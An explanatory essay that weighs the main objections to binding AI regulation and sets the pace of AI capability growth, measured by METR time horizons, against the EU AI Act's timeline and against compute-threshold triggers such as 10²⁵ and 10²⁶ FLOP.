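# Can AI regulation keep pace with the technology and reach state-backed or secret projects abroad?

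## The three objections and what would answer them

AI regulation is the law governing how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. The European Union enacted a general statute, the AI Act, in 2024. Laws in California and New York that place transparency and safety duties on developers of the most capable models took effect in 2026, according to Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution. China began earlier, and Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations there since 2021. The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 created a programme in which companies may let agencies test powerful new models thirty days before release. A company that joins makes a voluntary commitment, a public promise that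 no one can legally enforce, whereas a binding rule is a legal duty with an enforcer and a penalty.

Opponents of binding rules on AI development usually give one of three reasons: law is too slow for the technology, rival states will not comply, or secret projects will evade the rules. The strong version of each reason implies that regulation is futile because no rule could change what matters. The weak version implies only that regulation is imperfect, because rules will arrive late, some states will cheat and some projects will go unregulated.

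The two versions need different evidence. A single rule that changed what leading developers did, in time to matter, would refute the claim that regulation is generally futile. No such example could refute the weak version, which is almost certainly true of AI, as it is of tax law. For the weak version, the useful questions are how much activity escapes the rule, how much damage that does, and how much the rule burdens the people who obey it, and the answers could count against a rule even if it isn't futile.

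### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on chips, specialised processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Companies install the chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply power, cooling and fast connections between them. During a training run, which can last for months, the chips process a vast body of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, to improve its outputs. To deploy the finished model, the developer runs it on servers and lets customers use it through an app or a programming interface. Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it.

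A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. The EU AI Act sets a threshold for extra duties at around 10²⁵ FLOP, and *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses that figure as its example of a limit on training. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 10,000 H100s would need about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Because companies use many kinds of chip, analysts convert computing capacity into H100-equivalents.

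Companies now plan on a much larger scale. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that Luma and Poolside, two relatively unknown AI startups, were each planning a 2-gigawatt site. If an H100 with its share of servers and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, 2 gigawatts would power well over a million of them. Chips and sites of this size are heavy, expensive and hard to move, but the model weights they produce are a computer file, which is much easier to move.

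### Too slow

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Larry Downes wrote in his 2009 book, *The Laws of Disruption*, that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". The policy analyst Adam Thierer takes up that line in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018). The bioethicist Wendell Wallach remarked in an essay on The Bridge (2018) that "There has always been a pacing problem," but he and others worry that the gap is widening.

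*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) makes the strongest legal case for the objection, arguing that lawmaking may be "structurally incapable" of catching up. The argument relies on what American lawyers call ossification. Before an agency can issue a rule, it must analyse costs and benefits, take public comment, pass executive review and prepare for the lawsuits it expects. By the time the rule takes effect, the practice it was aimed at may have changed, and amending the rule means repeating most of the process. Meanwhile, old statutes come to cover situations their drafters never imagined. Dickinson's example is a federal anti-hacking law from the 1980s. In a 2021 Supreme Court case, the government argued that a police officer had broken this law by looking up a licence plate for personal reasons in a database the officer had permission to use. The Court disagreed, six to three, partly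 because the government's reading would have made criminals of millions of ordinary computer users. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier 2025) compares durable, technology-specific AI statutes to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake".

Acting earlier doesn't easily solve the problem, because of what is known as the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, the economy has come to depend on the technology. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on this second half: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Thierer treats the dilemma as the pacing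 problem again, with a built-in argument for restricting technology early, but that reading misses much of what Collingridge recommended. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, making decisions easy to correct and choosing systems that tolerate mistakes. These remedies allow for error, so they suit a regulator better than a general instruction to hurry or to wait.

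Dickinson recommends the common law instead of new statutes. The common law is the body of principles on negligence, fraud, defamation and the like that judges extend case by case. It is also binding law, enforced by courts, so the strong claim of futility covers only technology-specific statutes and regulations, not law in general. Dickinson and Frazier also accept that legislators can make a statute less rigid with an expiry date, a delayed start or a compulsory review, though they doubt that politicians will bother. The common law is limited too, because it acts mainly after someone has suffered a harm and can prove who caused it. That may be enough for a defamed person, but it is a poor fit for a harm too large for any company to compensate.

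Rinehart's *The Value of Waiting* (2025) goes further and treats the lag as useful. It applies the concept of a "real option" from finance to regulation. A regulator who waits keeps the option to act later with better information, and a hasty law loses some of the value of that option. This reasoning works as long as the option still exists later. Collingridge argued that it often doesn't, so the case for waiting depends on how reversible the damage is.

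History counts against the futility objection, but only where the damage done before regulation catches up is recoverable. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that rich democracies have cut pollution and run civil aviation very safely despite the dilemma. It describes a recurring pattern in which regulation trails the technology for years and then catches up, as it did with car pollution. The article's list of the hardest cases includes "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a fair description of general-purpose AI.

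The evidence from AI regulation so far is mixed. China wrote its rules on generative AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they took effect in mid-2023. Sheehan explains that Beijing issues narrow rules one after another and often leaves the details to technical standards. This suggests that part of the delay elsewhere comes from how governments choose to legislate. The EU had more trouble keeping up. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no category for general-purpose AI, as Tekla Emborg pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023), and negotiators were still arguing over how to cover such models in the last weeks of 2023. Comparing how long a given rule takes to adopt or amend with how long the danger takes to develop would settle whether that rule can keep pace. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, thinks the law will usually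 be too slow and settles for "soft law", meaning standards and codes that no court enforces, as the least bad choice.

### Rivals will not comply

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours arms control on AI first of all because "Beijing intends to cheat". They expect American developers to mostly obey a treaty because the rule of law would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own developers did not. A treaty binding both countries would then slow only the United States, which is ahead. They cite Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on nuclear arms control as precedents. Koonin reaches a similar conclusion without any claim about Chinese intentions, arguing that states comply when they lose little by it and defect when they would lose a lot, and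 that AI matters too much to military power for them to lose little by restraint.

American politicians raise the same worry against purely domestic rules. An article in Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Sheehan recounts that President Trump called off an earlier version of the June 2026 order hours before the signing, saying that the United States was leading China and nothing should get in the way of that.

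There are two independent claims here: that China would break an agreement, and that a country which regulates its own developers will fall behind.

Sheehan's evidence from China bears on the claim that regulation makes a country fall behind. For four years China has had the heaviest AI regulation in the world. Developers must register public models and test them before release on thousands of politically sensitive questions, and a model has to give "correct" answers to at least 90 per cent. Some companies waited months for approval. Over the same period Chinese AI largely caught up with American AI. Sheehan attributes this not to the rules but mainly to talent, capital and computing power, which have since helped American companies regain some of their advantage. So heavy regulation and fast progress can coexist. But China's rules deal mostly with what models say to the public. A cap on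 training compute would limit capability directly, and the Chinese record is a weak guide to how much that would slow a country's progress.

No AI treaty exists yet, so nobody can observe how China would behave under one. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, objects to casting China as the difficult last participant in a system that others must build first, given how much oversight it already has. That oversight proves that China can restrain its companies, but not that it would do so for a rival's benefit.

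Supporters of an agreement mostly concede that the United States and China don't trust each other. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational for each side if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the two countries that would restrict the scale of training. The proposal relies heavily on verification, meaning checks that each party is doing what it agreed to do. Dodge and Hochberg reply that proprietary models make effective verification impossible. The disagreement is therefore over whether inspectors could catch a violation early enough to allow a response. An intention to cheat would matter much less if they could, but otherwise even a sincere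 Chinese signature would do little to reassure Washington.

Dodge and Hochberg also think China is within reach, although they consider treaties futile. They want the United States to restrict its adversaries' access to the technology, a form of control that does not require China's consent.

### Secret projects will escape

Koonin makes this objection directly: "A bedroom (or a bunker) can be a laboratory." The methods are published, the chips are on sale, and a developer can rent computing power with a credit card. Koonin argues that nobody can tell from outside whether a rented cluster is training a language model or running a weather forecast. A developer can send the finished weights across a border in seconds. A nuclear weapons programme, by contrast, needs enrichment plants and special materials that inspectors can look for.

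Someone in a bedroom can run or modify an open-weight model, and no regulator will notice. They can't train a frontier model there, because the leading sites draw gigawatts of power. Koonin's example of an undetectable training run is a model with 70 billion parameters, a moderate size by current standards, and even then the cloud company knows that a customer is using a great many chips. A secret project in a bunker is a more serious possibility, because a state can pay for the power and construction.

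Whether Koonin is right depends on how much computation a dangerous capability requires and how quickly that amount is falling. If it stays near what frontier models use, a hidden project has to acquire and power a very large number of chips without anyone noticing. If a few hundred chips become enough, Koonin is right. A developer can also make a project easier to hide by spreading one training run over several smaller sites, or by stealing finished weights and skipping most of the training.

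Researchers are more hopeful about sites that their owners have reported. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford, judges that checks on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose hardware in the data centres and add a jointly verified centre to process the results without exposing secrets. The study also expects severe political obstacles to detailed checks on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. These checks would not find unreported sites. To find those, the LessWrong post proposes monitoring key points in AI infrastructure for signs that someone is preparing a large run, much as banks watch for money laundering. This approach has no record of catching anyone yet.

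Koonin still supports transparency duties for developers in the United States and narrow international agreements, for instance on AI systems that help design biological weapons. But Koonin rejects a comprehensive treaty on AI development, arguing that national self-interest and the difficulty of verification would make it futile.

### Four kinds of project

A case from June 2026 shows why "out of reach" needs breaking down. The US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, as Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* recounts. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and it noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability at issue. The order reached its target. The capability was available elsewhere, from developers in quite different legal positions.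 A regulator may fail to reach four kinds of project:

- Undisclosed work inside a known company. The regulator knows the company and has legal power over it, but has not heard about a particular model or experiment. A duty that starts at public release, for example, misses a model that the company keeps for its own use.
- An open company abroad. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model shook Silicon Valley in January 2025, made no secret of its existence. Finding such a company is easy, and the difficulty is jurisdiction.
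- A state-backed programme known to exist. Luma's 2-gigawatt site is to stand in Saudi Arabia, and its partner there, Humain, has the backing of the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Other governments can read about the schedule in the press. They cannot fine the Saudi state.
- A covert project. A state or company hides the whole undertaking, including the fact that it exists, from those entitled to know. Los Alamos, where American scientists designed the atomic bomb, was a town of this sort in 1943: it appeared on no map and its scientists had cover stories, as AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes.

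Failure to regulate one kind of project is little evidence about the others. A government that could never find a secret state project like Los Alamos might still make DeepSeek follow its rules as a condition of selling to its citizens. A project can also change from one kind to another, for example when a government takes over part of a known company's work and classifies it.

For someone drafting or judging a binding rule, it makes sense to start at home by measuring how far the law lags behind the technology. The next step is to choose whether the rule should apply to a model, a company, a quantity of computation or a use, and to write it so that officials can revise it quickly. Earlier controls on dangerous technologies with both civilian and military uses give some idea of what to expect when a rule meets determined opponents. It makes sense only after this work to extend the rule to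 companies abroad, bargain with a rival government over limits, check the data centres that each side declares, and search for undeclared ones.

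## Measuring how far the law lags behind AI

A regulator can measure the lag by comparing, over the same period, how quickly AI models improve and how long a rule takes to go from its first public draft to a duty companies must obey. The best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon", introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Measuring the law's pace requires only dates. The EU's AI Act is a good test because it is a broad statute with a public timetable, which legislators have already had to change.

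### How fast the models improve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined the 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours, the curve puts the model's chance of success at 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

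A model's time horizon measures how hard a task it can do, not how long it can work alone, as people often assume. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

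The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed harder tasks because by May 2026 its older set could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

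The pace has picked up. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days, or six and a half months, across all models in the series since 2019. Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than every 3.6 months, though this compares only two points, measured on different sets of tasks. All these figures are for public models and exclude any stronger ones that companies have built but not released.

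### How long the AI Act took

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. Most duties fell on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or help the police. These providers would have to manage risks, meet requirements on data quality and assess their own products before selling them. The draft had no category for a model that could do all of these jobs and many others.

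OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following week the Council, which represents the member states, adopted a version of the Act with a short provision on general-purpose AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for what it called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy still opposed binding duties on such models in November 2023. Negotiators reached a deal that December, with extra duties for the largest models, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

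Most of the EU AI Act's duties started later. Developers of general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. If a rule is fully binding only once a regulator can penalize violations, the EU's rules for these models became fully binding 44 months after ChatGPT appeared.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those deadlines, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI inside regulated products until 2 August 2028.

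The duties were postponed because the standards, guidance and regulators that companies needed in order to comply were not all in place. The Act requires, for instance, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and relies on technical standards to define this for a particular product. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission then missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Many member states were also late in naming the national authorities that would supervise the duties. If the original date had stood, companies could have been fined under requirements that were still undefined, and in some countries they would have had no regulator to consult.

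The Omnibus did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models or for most transparency duties. These transparency duties, which include telling people that they are talking to a machine and labelling deepfakes, applied from 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market got four extra months to comply with some of the machine-readable marking requirements. The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, which can now carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover.

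The general-purpose duties probably stayed on schedule partly because they depended on fewer people. The AI Office enforces them centrally, so they did not depend on 27 governments appointing regulators, and a code of practice stood in for the missing standards.

The Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will take effect 79 months after the law was proposed. About half of that time, 40 months, falls after the Act entered into force. A faster vote would not have shortened those 40 months, although critics of slow lawmaking tend to focus on the debate before a vote.

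### What two years of rule-making costs

Suppose a legislature needs two years to turn a proposal into a legal duty, which is much quicker than the EU managed. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times in those two years (24/3.6) and grow about 100-fold. If the best models could do 27-hour tasks when legislators started work, the best models would be able to do 2,700-hour tasks by the time they finished, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person.

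Small errors in the doubling time change this result a lot. If the true doubling time is 10 per cent longer, the factor falls to about 67, and if it is 10 per cent shorter, the factor rises to about 170. At the 196-day doubling time METR measured for the whole period since 2019, the factor would be only 13. But even at that pace, a slow process falls far behind. The period from April 2021 to August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, was long enough for eight such doublings, a factor of about 250.

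In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

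A hundredfold longer time horizon also doesn't make a model a hundred times more capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two to thirty minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost regularly with the time people needed. The best models have long since passed 30 minutes, so recent doublings are probably more comparable with one another than the early ones were.

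### Benchmarks, real work and harm

METR measures the time horizon on tasks that a computer can mark. Developers improve models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, which is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. For example, when the models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its own capabilities index, on real tasks from its office. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

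In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap between the time horizons predicted from benchmark scores and those observed in practice, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their own research. At an 80 per cent success rate, the predicted horizon was 33 times as long as the observed one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

Whether that gap is stable matters a great deal to legislators. If real work always trailed the benchmark by a factor of 33, it would be about 18 months behind at the current pace, and capability would still grow a hundredfold in two years. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If so, the doubling time for real work is longer than 3.6 months, and capability would grow less than a hundredfold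 in two years. But four months at one company is a short record, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has published less. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

Even an accurate measure of AI's capabilities would not show how much harm it does. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI affects society. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs will still have to go through clinical trials that take years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, finds that in some safety-critical fields the use of AI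 lags its invention by decades.

This makes the EU's long postponement look less serious. The postponed duties cover hospitals, employers, banks and police forces, which tend to adopt new technology slowly. The duties for general-purpose models, where capability matters most, stayed on schedule. But some employers and lenders already use the systems covered by the postponed duties, and the people they turn down will go another 16 months without the Act's protection.

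Other harms don't depend on institutions changing. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to Verfassungsblog, whereas Facebook took four and a half years. A criminal can use a model to help break into a computer network without waiting for a clinical trial or procurement approval. For such misuse, growth in capability is a better guide to the danger than the pace of adoption in business, although the harm may still come in jumps. For example, however much a model improves at programming, it doesn't add to the danger from biological weapons until it can give useful help with one.

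The lag also matters more for some rules than for others. A duty to tell customers that they are talking to a machine makes as much sense for a model with a 2,700-hour horizon as for one with a 27-hour horizon, but a rule that prescribes a particular safety test may be useless after the horizon has doubled two or three times.

### Faster rules

Governments have sometimes regulated AI much faster than the EU did in the main part of the AI Act. Counting from the first public text to the date a duty applies gives a wide range:

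| Rule | First public text | Duty applies | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules on AI chips | October 2022 | October 2022 | under 1 |
| China's measures on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | November 2025 (the Omnibus proposal) | December 2026 | 12 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 |
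| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 |

China's internet regulator published its draft rules on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. It took comments for a month, issued the final text in July and brought it into force on 15 August. Even at today's pace, the time horizon would little more than double in those four months. Officials also changed the rules substantially in that time. The final measures exempted models not offered to the public and dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content. The regulator could move this fast because it was issuing "interim" measures under existing data and cybersecurity laws and needed no vote in a legislature.

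The US Commerce Department was faster still. It published its controls on advanced chips on 7 October 2022, and they took effect in stages over the next two weeks. Congress had given the department the power to issue them in a 2018 statute and had exempted export controls from most of the notice-and-comment procedure that slows other American agencies. The public therefore commented after the rule was already in force. The table somewhat understates how long the rule took, because officials had worked on it in private for an unknown time before publication. The speed also made the rule worse, and the department had to tighten it a year later after Nvidia sold China chips designed to fall just below the limits.

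Nudification apps use AI to produce realistic fake nude pictures of real people. The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not mention them. European legislators added a ban on them during the negotiations, after users of the chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the turn of the year. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, together with one on AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material. This is the most encouraging of the three examples for a democracy, because the ban went through an elected parliament. It was also politically easy, because few people would defend such apps, other laws already covered much of the conduct, and a bill that needed to pass by August was already being negotiated.

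All three rules had a narrow target, and the officials or legislators behind them could use an existing power or bill. They show that a government can act within one to four doublings when those conditions hold, but they are poor evidence that a legislature could write a general law on frontier models as quickly.

### The value and the price of waiting

Rinehart, who likens the power to regulate to a financial option, doubts that closing the gap should be the aim. AI would not go unregulated in the United States if lawmakers waited, Rinehart argues. More than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents bear on it, and agencies can already protect consumers and recall products. Rinehart's main target is hasty state laws. Rinehart accepts that uncertainty about future rules is itself a cost for companies, but argues that a badly designed law could leave them worse off.

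Suppose a rule adopted now would prevent a serious harm that has probability p of occurring while regulators wait. Let L be the part of that harm that no later rule could undo, and C the loss caused by adopting a rule now that turns out to be unnecessary or badly aimed. Waiting is better when (1 − p) × C is greater than p × L. If p is 10 per cent, waiting is better as long as L is less than nine times C.

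That condition probably holds for much of what AI does. A company can correct a misleading label, and a court can compensate someone who was refused a loan by a faulty system. The condition fails when L is very large, as it would be if someone started an epidemic with a model's help. Some ordinary steps in AI development are also irreversible. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a later duty to test models before release cannot affect the copies people have already downloaded.

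Rinehart responds to critics who say the risks are too high to wait by arguing that existing tools are robust, that speculative risks should be handled at the federal level, and that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks. Detection is valuable, but it helps only if there is time to act on what it finds. It may also need its own binding rule, since a company has little reason to volunteer bad news about an unreleased model.

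The comparison with finance is also weak because an investor can exercise an option in a moment, while a legislature that waits for clear evidence before starting work gets its rule years later. The harm can continue throughout that time. L therefore has to include all the irreversible harm done between the decision to act and the day the duty applies, which makes waiting much more harmful for a government that takes 51 months than for one that takes four.

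Acting too early also does less harm when a legislature can correct itself. The EU took eight months to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems and did so before they applied, although companies had already spent money preparing for the original date.

A government can keep much of the benefit of waiting if it shortens the time it would need to act. In 2018, Congress gave the Commerce Department the export-control power that the department used on chips four years later. For AI models, a government could similarly appoint the regulator and commission the technical standards before deciding whether to impose a legal duty, since those two steps delayed the AI Act after it had passed.

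## Deciding what a rule should attach to

Every binding rule needs a trigger, the fact that brings a company or product under it. Rules on AI mostly use one of four: the amount of computation used to train a model, what the model can do, the size of the company that built it, or what the model is used for. These change at very different speeds, so the choice of trigger largely determines how soon a rule goes out of date. It also determines what a regulator has to find out before enforcing the rule.

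| Trigger | What the regulator must observe | How fast it dates | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips, running time and training records | In one to two years | Misses efficiently trained models and computation added after training |
| Measured capability | Results of tests on the model | The danger stays the same, but tests wear out in months or a few years | The answer comes late, and developers have a reason not to look |
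| Company | Accounts showing revenue or research spending | More slowly | Misses small, new and state-run developers |
| Use | What customers do with the system | Slowly for familiar uses | Misses unforeseen uses and harm that starts with the developer |

### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The California and New York laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. California legislators had already used that figure in SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that no research had shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP. SB 1047's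 supporters mostly defended the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

The standard estimate of training compute is

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much computation again, which brings the total to six operations. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for these the formula counts only that fraction.

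By the formula, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could finish in about four weeks. The total would be nearly ten times the EU's line but 4 per cent under the American one. Training the same model on 42 trillion tokens would put it over both.

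When the margin is that thin, whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on which stages of training are counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that developers once spent about 99 per cent of training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025 observers put the share of later stages, such as reinforcement learning, at 10 to 20 per cent. If the formula's 9.6 × 10²⁵ covers pretraining alone and later stages make up a tenth of the total, the total is 1.07 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. California's law counts those later stages.

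Other cases are harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computation that produced artificial training data, or a stretch of training that failed and had to be restarted. A model might keep learning after its release, so that its training never ends. Or a model above the threshold might produce a more efficient design for a successor that stays below it. Legislators could answer all of these questions, but states may answer them differently, and developers will have an incentive to choose whichever counting method keeps them under the threshold.

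### How the threshold erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, a trend known as algorithmic progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. For language models between 2012 and 2023, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives a halving time of about eight months, or roughly a threefold gain each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never been given the same tests, and estimated a gain of about sixfold a year.

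At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 10²⁶/6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two years later. The compute needed would fall below even the EU's threshold after 15 months. At the older, threefold rate, it would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years and would fall below the EU's threshold a month later.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips also deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year. Combined with the sixfold rate, that would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $1.6 million in two years.

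These figures probably overstate what a small developer could do. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Some of the sixfold gain may therefore disappear in a run one thirty-sixth the size.

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, which makes it hard to check how far the erosion has gone. But on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, added that some of the models had used far less and that outsiders generally overestimated the company's training compute, according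 to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed the low figure includes the later stages of training, so leaving out reinforcement learning doesn't explain it. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, guesses that the largest Claude models used more than 10²⁶. If so, the American threshold still covers Anthropic's biggest models but misses others that were at the frontier when they came out.

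Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Outsiders can't check this while competitors keep their figures secret.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes the change. A draft federal bill from Anthropic uses the 10²⁵ line, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He also argues that small companies would find the fixed costs hardest to bear, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which puts leading models at around 10²⁷ FLOP. Kaplan's disclosure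 shows that a model can be at the frontier with less than a tenth of that, but it doesn't address his argument about costs.

### Too many models and too few

Sacks is right that a fixed threshold catches more models every year. The first known model above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 projection drops to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if it booms. For the EU's 10²⁵ line, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

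Epoch AI's main projection assumes the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. It covers only publicly known models and counts all versions built on one pretrained model as a single model. If outsiders have overestimated other companies' training compute as they did Anthropic's, fewer models than projected will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

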